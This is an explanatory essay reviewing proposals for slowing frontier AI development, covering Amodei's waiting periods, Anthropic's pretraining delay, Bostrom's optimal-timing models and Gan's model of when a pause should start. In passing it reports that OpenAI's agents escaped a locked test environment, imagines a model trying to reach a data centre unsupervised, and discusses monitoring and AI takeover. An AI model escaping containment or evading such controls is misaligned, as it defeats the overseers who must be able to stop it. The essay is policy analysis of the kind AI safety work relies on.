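The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period for using new models in AI research, which Lifland considered too short. It would apply only to significantly stronger models, and an agency could make it much longer. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Such a delay has some of the advantages of a threshold without anyone having to choose one. It has little effect when models improve slowly, because the older model is nearly as good, and a larger effect when they improve quickly. The AI Futures Project thought in August that sceptics might accept a similar rule for this reason. Officials would still have to decide which models count as significantly stronger.

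But a 60-day wait doesn't gain much time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). The delay is longer than 60 days because the wait applies to one model after another, but it is still only about four months because researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland found roughly the same delay, but both estimates come from the same group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right. Unless the model is badly wrong, an agency would need to make the wait much longer to gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

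Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He also thinks a responsible company can get other companies to follow its example. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

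In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming. He also points out that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to race.

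Like Lifland's disagreement with Amodei, this one is about how hard alignment is, and whether a slowdown is enough depends on the answer. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind, but without a law the company would decide for itself whether to stop. Dickens had the same worry about companies that promise to stop later.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed pretraining from November to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to alignment and related work. It says that no incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI paused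 after its agents escaped.

This makes Anthropic's delay the closest thing so far to the conditional pause that people imagined in 2023. The company decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of safety than it had, and it delayed the training run to reach that standard. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide whether it has met it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

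That fairly describes what Anthropic might lose from the delay, but if Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right, a late training run barely slows AI progress. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn.

But it covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it doesn't count any safety gained during the six weeks. Better security could matter a great deal if it keeps someone from stealing the next model. Moving 100 people to alignment work may also achieve more than the late start does, since it takes them off capabilities research as well.

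Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic's trial of a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. In September he compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay he changed the 50 to 85, and he still thinks the driver has to stop.

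He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait lasted the full 14 days, they would total only twelve weeks. No company in a close race can wait much longer than that alone without falling too far behind, so most of the extra year or two that Amodei wants would have to come from laws or agreements with his competitors.

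## The case for waiting until AI is already improving itself

Any slowdown may be short, so some people would save as much of it as possible for when AI is already improving itself, because they expect safety research to achieve the most then.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in detail for delaying late in AI development. He builds a series of mathematical models of the best time to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He uses the term almost interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI).

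### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born in the future, and would treat human extinction as far worse because it would prevent all those lives. He leaves that analysis for later work.

On the person-affecting view, delay is very harmful because about 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares the world to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a risky operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the patient may die first.

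In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If a successful launch lowered everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Even if the launch had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life would be 700 years. Launching gives a longer expected life until the chance of killing everyone reaches about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

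The 1,400-year figure matters a great deal here, but in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point.

### How long to wait

The more useful models include the option of delaying launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. For example, a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. In his model, waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies each year before it and never benefits.

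The best time to launch is when these effects balance, which happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), or about 19 percent here. In this formula, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk (about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10 percent a year). Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved.

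Most people would consider a 19 percent chance of killing everyone enormous. Taking that risk is the best choice in the model because every death counts equally, whether people die one by one of old age or the whole species dies at once.

The best delay depends on the starting risk and on how quickly research lowers it:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
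| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31.4 years where Bostrom's has 14.3, because his formula gives 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the error in his table. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research lowers it slowly. If research lowers it quickly, a few years is enough, and if research barely lowers it, waiting gains little.

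Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions, which change some of the answers a lot. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, it's best to launch immediately in the basic model. If people also care 3 percent less about each year further into the future, the best delay becomes 29 years, because the extra centuries of life are worth less to them. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Most of us would refuse a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying, which suggests that we value extra years less when we already have many. Adding that assumption makes the best delay 4.4 years.

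When research lowers a 50 percent risk by 50 percent a year, however, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under all of these assumptions. So the answer is fairly stable if the safety yield is high, meaning that each month of research lowers the danger a lot, but it depends on values that people disagree about if the yield is low.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

To decide when a pause should happen, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from the period between its creation and its wide deployment. Before AGI, safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and he expects moderate progress. Once AGI exists, they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He calls this a "safety windfall".

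He assumes that research lowers the risk at a rate of 5 or 10 percent a year before AGI, 70 percent a year for about the first four months after it, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. If AGI is five years away, the rate until then is 10 percent, and a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If the chance of catastrophe today is 20 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it is 80 percent, the best pause is three years.

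These durations follow largely from what Bostrom assumes. A pause is best in 44 of his 56 cases. In 32 of those, the best pause is 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the times at which he assumes that safety research slows down. He offers those times as plausible guesses, so we learn little from the lengths of the pauses. The claim that safety research speeds up once AGI arrives is more plausible, but it's also an assumption, which Gan tests in a separate mathematical model of the best start date for a pause.

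If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, it would often be best to do so. With AGI five years away and a 20 percent starting risk, the best plan is to build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At a starting risk of 80 percent, hurrying no longer helps. Bostrom summarizes his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down during the final scaling-up and deployment.

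This goes further than wanting to save a pause for takeoff, since someone can think late pauses achieve the most without wanting to hurry beforehand. Bostrom would also start the pause later than most proposals for a takeoff pause would, ideally once AGI exists. In his main models, the finished system is harmless until someone launches it, so it can't escape while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment, so this assumption probably makes waiting until AGI exists look safer than it would be. In one variation, he doubles the ordinary death rate once AGI arrives, to allow for new weapons or wars, which shortens the best pause only modestly.

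Bostrom also considers researchers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. He assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 10 percent progress beforehand, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

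### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom doesn't think that his models support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people are less willing to pause when it would help.
- Badly designed rules add costs and paperwork without reducing the real risks.
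- Development continues underground or in less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military, where there is less oversight and more interest in destructive uses.
- Nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the race between countries.
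- Countries sign an agreement and then cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- The pause causes a recession, and a gloomier public starts to see the world as a fight over limited resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers, from existing AI or from other sources, that better AI could have reduced.
- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, and society becomes more totalitarian.
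- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Campaigning leads to extremism or violence and makes careful policy impossible.
- AI companies and their allies close ranks, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.
- A short pause turns into a permanent ban, and nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence.

One reader replied that several of the listed dangers are ways of failing to get a real pause, and so are no reason to avoid one. Most of the dangers could arise whenever the pause began, and some, such as cheating, are worse in a late pause.

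Bostrom is fairly positive about a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is often best in his models. A government moratorium could last longer, though he thinks it could also outlast its usefulness. He considers a strict international ban the most likely to become permanent. He is more open to a limited deal in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

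### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Most critics objected to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that existing people want more than long and healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy, and they want the world not to end and to understand the world they live in. Bostrom replied that caring about one's children favours a longer wait, but caring about one's parents favours a shorter one. He thought that AI could help people understand the world better, and that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

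Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was much harsher. He thought the view was about as good a basis for public decisions as the preferences of someone who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he wouldn't call it correct, all things considered. He thinks it's worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Another commenter supported him by citing a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

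These replies defend writing the paper well, but its practical advice still depends heavily on the premise. One reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The reader admitted that the method was crude, and chose the tenth without calculating what future generations are worth. Still, many people would probably accept that trade.

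This objection weakens the case for "swift to harbor" more than the case for "slow to berth". Someone who cares about future generations has little reason to hurry towards AGI, but might still want to spend most of a pause at the point when safety research is most effective.

Another critic started from Bostrom's footnote 21, which notes that the probability of doom in his models could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. On that reading, the simplest model rates a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The critic thought almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet the gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild.

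Bostrom replied that he meant only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, in a model that ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and not that such a risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are identical. The critic answered that the comparison works just as well against the later models, with smaller percentages. In the basic timing model, for example, a 50 percent risk that falls by 5 percent a year leads to a launch when the risk reaches 32 percent.

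Bostrom's distinction is somewhat persuasive, since we usually judge killing more harshly than taking risks. But people who launch a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone impose that risk on billions of others, and "letting technology progress" understates this.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper without its premises, as a vague argument for going faster. Bostrom called this plausible and said he wasn't especially good at staying on message. The record so far is mixed. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes the abstract with its person-affecting premise included. But Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. This is only a slight misreading, since Bostrom does advise moving quickly towards AGI, but his advice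 holds only for someone who accepts the person-affecting premise.

Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would change his answer. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might be best to wait 50 years before launching AGI. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a large gap because deaths are the main harm from waiting in his models. He told one reader that AI short of AGI might speed up this research, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

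### Why a fixed limit on computing power buys time too early

The AI Futures Project also thinks that time is most valuable late in takeoff, but it doesn't rely on Bostrom's premise, since its aim is to lower the chance that AI takes over. In August it used this view to criticise one of its own proposals, a fixed limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on improving models.

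Progress speeds up during takeoff, so a limit that slows every stage of development by the same factor adds most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. If every stage takes four times as long, a stage that would have lasted a year gains three years, while one that would have lasted a month gains only three months. The group would rather have the extra time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter models could help with alignment research and with governing AI.

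The group's proposed rule would bar the use of models in AI research until about nine months after their training, which times the delay somewhat better. In the group's projections, this rule allows faster progress than a computing limit while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong. Regulators could also test models' abilities regularly and tighten a computing limit as the models improve. So the criticism applies mainly to a computing limit that stays fixed throughout takeoff.

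### Limiting risk each month

The group's ideal in August was the monthly limit on risk, which it calls safety-case-based pacing. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular way. The government would take a weighted average of the outside assessors' estimates of a company's risk, using the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe afterwards.

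A limit on monthly risk can make a slowdown come late in AI development without anyone choosing a date. Suppose a company working at full speed runs a risk of 0.2 percent a month while its models are weak. A limit of 1 percent wouldn't slow it down. If the same pace with much stronger models carried a risk of 5 percent a month, the company would have to slow down or find a safer way of working.

Besides slowing down, it could keep its models' written reasoning readable, have other AI systems monitor the models, or give a named person authority to withdraw a model that behaves badly. To convince the assessors, it might also need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught trying to reach a data centre without supervision.

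Companies or governments could corrupt the estimates, and the method also has weaknesses because it looks at one company a few months at a time. A company might keep its own risk low while neglecting slower alignment research that would matter years later. Assessors might also overlook the harm a company does by building a strong model that China can steal or copy. If security is poor, it may be better to keep models weak for longer, as a fixed computing limit does.

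The event whose probability the assessors are estimating is also hard to define. They could wait for an obvious sign of an AI takeover, such as a billion deaths, but governments might lose the power to intervene long before that. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, is more useful but vaguer, and people might not agree on it.

Even with a clear definition, the assessors may not be able to tell when a company goes from slightly under the monthly limit of 1 percent to slightly over it. METR's existing risk report doesn't put numbers on the risk, and Bostrom assumes that the tests he imagines usually can't tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. If the assessors' estimates rise too slowly as models improve, the limit won't slow companies down late in takeoff, when the group most wants it to.

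## A mathematical model of the best start date

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project want most of a slowdown to come late in AI development, when stronger models should make safety research more productive. But stronger models are also more dangerous to have around, and waiting exposes the world to some risks that earlier safety research could have reduced. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines these effects in one mathematical model to find the start date that lowers the chance of catastrophe the most.

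Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes the main inputs for the model from the AI Futures Project's August example, including an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Month zero is when the Automated Coder arrives, so a pause then is a threshold pause and any later pause is a takeoff pause. The model doesn't cover pausing today.

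### How capability, knowledge and danger grow

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, a lab uses half of its computing power to improve its models, 5 percent to do safety research and the rest to serve customers. Its research speeds up because its computing power doubles every six months and because its models get better at helping, until the same computing power achieves ten times as much as at the start. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so the lab needs four times as much to work twice as fast.

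Over 18 months, computing power grows eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Better AI models speed it up another tenfold, so research ends up about 28 times as fast as at the beginning. Capability rises slowly for the first year and then much faster. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In the basic scenario, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share of computing power reduces the danger of all later models by 8.3 percent. Gan calls the stock of knowledge S and multiplies all danger by e^(−S). Each month adds 0.086 to S, and adding 0.69 halves the danger. Extra computing power has diminishing returns. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

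Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan works backwards to get the 8.3 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent risk that the AI Futures Project expected under strict limits as the result of a one-year pause at the Automated Coder, then picks the productivity that produces it. This reading is questionable because a limit on risk would mostly slow companies down later in takeoff.

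The danger itself has two sources. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. It continues for as long as the model is in use, because the model could act against its developers' wishes at any time. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast. A pause stops step hazard, but the state hazard of the current model continues. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Gan assumes that each source accounts for half of the danger at full speed. The hazard at any moment is

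(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is how quickly capability is rising.

Hazard adds up over time to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a total of 1.386. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 when takeoff begins to 1.20 when it ends. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest.

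### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the lab stops improving its models for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. The benefit is the knowledge it gains in that month, m, which lowers all the hazard still ahead, A. A small gain in knowledge removes about the same fraction of the hazard, so the month saves m × A. The cost is the state hazard of living with the current model for an extra month, w. The value of the month is

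v = mA − w

and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe when v is above zero.

At the start, m is 0.086, the full hazard of 1.386 is still ahead, and the loss from waiting is 0.002. The value of the first month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which is enough to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Each further month helps a little less, because the earlier months have already reduced the hazard ahead. A year lowers the chance to 40 percent, because m was chosen to give that result.

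A month's pause becomes less valuable as development continues, because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current model is more dangerous. At month 15.9, about 0.93 of the hazard is still ahead, so a month of research reduces the hazard by about 0.08. The month of waiting also adds about 0.08, roughly 35 times as much as at the start. After that, a pause makes catastrophe more likely, since the lab spends extra time with a very dangerous model and learns too little to make up for it. Capability at that point is a little under 60 percent of the way up the scale, so pausing stops being useful well before the models reach full strength.

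How the lab uses its computing power during the pause changes these dates slightly. If it moves its research computing power to safety work, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, as in the simplest pause the AI Futures Project proposed, it learns half as fast, and pausing helps only until month 14.8.

Gan traces the formula to Bostrom's paper and to a simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021. In Binder's model, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, until it builds a superintelligent system that can protect it. Safety research makes that system less risky each year. People should build it once another year of research would reduce its risk by no more than the outside risk they would face while waiting. If the outside risk is 0.1 percent a year and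 research cuts the system's risk by a tenth each year, they should go ahead when the system's risk has fallen to about 1 percent. A government that feared attack and put the outside risk at 1 percent a year would go ahead when the system's risk was about 9 percent.

Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making the system safe enough for a frightened government to launch but still too risky for humanity as a whole. In his model, the harm from waiting comes from the rest of the world and stays the same. The start date of a pause matters so much in Gan's model because the harm from waiting comes from the AI and grows with each new AI system.

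### Comparing start dates

To compare longer pauses, Gan makes each one last twelve months, the time the AI Futures Project estimates China would need to catch up if the US stopped. The lab moves its research computing power into safety work for the year, then follows its original path a year late. Its total computing power quadruples during the pause, so following that path takes only an eighth of the total instead of half.

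In the basic scenario, it's best to start the pause at once. A one-year pause starting at the Automated Coder lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. This ranking holds whatever the productivity of safety research, so it doesn't depend on the questionable 8.3 percent, as long as productivity stays constant, the knowledge gained keeps its value, and stronger models are more dangerous.

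People who favour a late pause would dispute the first two conditions. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, and lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests a version in which productivity triples by the end of takeoff, a version in which half of the knowledge is lost along the way, and a version with both:

| Productivity at the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
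|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the productivity doesn't move the best start by itself, because a year's pause at the beginning already removes almost 90 percent of the later hazard. Better research could therefore remove little more, and waiting for it leaves the early months unprotected. Losing half the knowledge moves the best start by about two months, for a gain of only 0.03 points.

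Waiting lowers the risk when research becomes more productive over time and what the lab learns goes out of date. By month 9.2, research is about 1.2 times as productive as at the start, and its results have less time to become outdated. When the lab reaches its most dangerous models, a pause that started in month 9.2 removes nearly 80 percent of their hazard, while a pause at the start removes about two thirds. The lab goes nine months without the extra protection, but in the basic scenario those months account for only about 6 percent of the total hazard. The later pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent.

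By month 9.2, half of takeoff's calendar time has passed, but capability has covered less than a fifth of the scale. So even under the assumptions that most favour waiting, the best pause starts long before the final stretch of takeoff, when the AI Futures Project most wants to slow down. This also holds if takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months. Starting at once is still best if all the knowledge carries over. If half is lost, the best start moves to month 21.3, when capability has covered roughly a sixth of the scale. If productivity also triples, the best start moves to month 26.1, when capability has covered roughly a quarter of the scale, and waiting gains about six points.

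The formula also helps explain why Bostrom recommends a much later pause. In his main models, the danger comes when people launch the finished system, so A stays the same however long they wait, and w comes only from ordinary deaths. The best time to pause is therefore when research is most productive. He also assumes that safety research becomes more than ten times as productive once AGI exists, while Gan tests at most a tripling. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that the danger arrives all at once has no reason to adopt Gan's start dates.

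### Pausing under a monthly limit

A regulator might also limit the hazard in any one month, as the AI Futures Project suggested. A pause would then have to meet three conditions. The lab must not have exceeded the limit before the pause starts. The hazard from the model it keeps during the pause must be below the limit. And the lab must learn enough, within the twelve months that the rival allows, to stay below the limit after the pause.

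Gan applies these tests to the version in which productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost. Under a limit of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 pass. A pause at the beginning would have to last 23.5 months to keep the final models below the limit, because the lab learns slowly from weak models and forgets half of what it learns. A pause that starts at month 13.5 needs to last twelve months. If the pause starts after month 15.8, the lab has already exceeded the limit.

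The limit of 0.15 makes the total risk worse here, because it applies only to the worst month, while the chance of catastrophe depends on all the months together. The best start date it permits, month 13.5, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for a start in month 9.2. The limit is also very loose, since it allows about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe every month. A limit of 0.30 permits any start between months 8.5 and 16.7, including the best one, month 9.2.

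None of these pauses meets the strictest limit, which is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. At full speed, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the limit even without counting step hazard, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, 18 for takeoff and 12 for the delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule can keep this limit without letting the rival catch up.

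Gan finds a plan that works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The lab does only safety research for the first year. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, using an eighth of its computing power, and spends the rest on more safety research. It reaches every milestone exactly one year late. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, or to 2 percent if research is as productive as assumed.

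But customers get no service for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of 13 percent of the value that customers would have received over five years, and the loss is this small only because most of that value comes at the end, when models are strongest. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to keep doubling its computing power every six months, which the plan depends on. In a milder and more believable plan, the lab does 7.5 months of safety research, then uses 21 percent of its computing power for research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. This plan loses 4.1 percent of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years, and leaves an 8 percent risk. It stays within the limit only if research is as productive as assumed, so evidence about that productivity would considerably reduce the value lost under a strict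 limit.

### Slowing down early or late

Gan also tests rules that slow development without stopping it, in ten versions of the model. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to later models, whether it also makes models stronger, and whether the danger continues after top-expert-dominating AI. In each version, the rules add up to the same one year of delay.

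One rule lets the lab develop at full speed until it reaches the monthly limit on risk, then makes it slow down just enough to stay there. This comes close to the late slowdown that the AI Futures Project hoped such a limit would produce, but in the basic scenario it only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 64.5 percent. The lab reaches the limit at about month 13 and then spends its extra year with models that are already dangerous. Requiring the lab to reserve minimum shares of its computing power for customers and safety research slows it from the beginning and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 16 percent.

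The chance of catastrophe also depends far more on the productivity of safety research under the monthly limit than under the minimum shares. If research is 1.5 times as productive as assumed, the chance is about 15 percent under the limit and about 7 percent under the minimum shares. If it is half as productive, the chance is about 96 percent under the limit and about 40 percent under the minimum shares. In that case the limit is worse than doing nothing, because the lab spends many more months at a high hazard.

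The limit beats the minimum shares in two of the ten versions, one in which research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and one in which research speeds up as computing power grows. The AI Futures Project expects late time to be most valuable under these conditions. But the limit's advantage is only two to three points, while in other versions it does worse by dozens of points. A regulator who isn't sure which version is true would do better to slow the lab from the start.

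This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Futures Project, which expected companies to respond to a limit by finding safer methods and preparing in advance. In Gan's version, the lab races until it hits the limit and only then moves computing power into safety research. A company that saw the limit coming could start safety research earlier, which would be more like an early slowdown.

### Pauses that teach nothing

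Gan finds that an early pause would help a little even if safety research achieved nothing (m = 0), because the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause. If the lab then goes back to using half of its computing power for research, it moves through the later levels faster than it would have without the pause, and spends less time with each of the more dangerous models.

A twelve-month pause at the start delays top-expert-dominating AI by only 5.2 months. The year of waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard and the faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A later pause subtracts about as much hazard but adds more, because the lab is waiting with a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel out if the pause starts in month 12.8, and a pause that starts in month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

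This surprising argument for an early pause depends on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. If rushed advances are more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause could do more harm than good. Many people who warn about computing power building up during a pause are worried about this.

Slowing down without learning anything is worse than pausing. The minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, and a rule that keeps labs from using their newest models for research raises it by 16.8. The lab advances the same total distance, so its step hazard is the same, but it spends longer with dangerous models. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same reasoning about technology in general to argue that faster progress can lower the risk of extinction, partly because people spend less time at each level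 of technology. For AI, this argument works only if people learn little about safety during the extra time that slower progress gives them.

### What the model leaves out

The model accounts for rivals only by requiring that no milestone come more than twelve months late. The rivals don't react to a pause or decide how fast to go. Gan (2026) models competition between labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In that model, three competing labs get through takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would stretch it to 69 months. If only one lab slows down to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds them all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) covers agreements between countries.

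Competition doesn't always lead to a race, though. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that both suffer if either one gets too far ahead of a slowly rising safety standard. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, only a slower pace is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Firms find it harder to keep to the slower pace if they can hide what their internal models can do.

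Gan also has the regulator choose a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research is, whereas a real government could start slowing development, watch the results and adjust. *Technology Speed Limits*, a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, covers that case. In their model, people learn about a dangerous technology both by waiting and by developing it further, and holding back today keeps open the option of stopping tomorrow if they discover it is too dangerous. This favours some restraint from the start, but also some continued development, because people learn partly by building the technology.

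The model starts at the Automated Coder, so it can't settle whether to pause now or wait for that threshold. Extending the formula to earlier dates gives a hint. Before the Automated Coder, waiting should do very little harm, and almost all the hazard is still ahead. The value of a month's pause therefore depends almost entirely on m, the protection that a month of research on today's models would give against much stronger ones. If m is as high today as it will be at the threshold, a month's pause now is worth about as much as one then. If today's research is less productive or its results go out of date, it's better to wait for the threshold, as long as people can still pause when they reach it.

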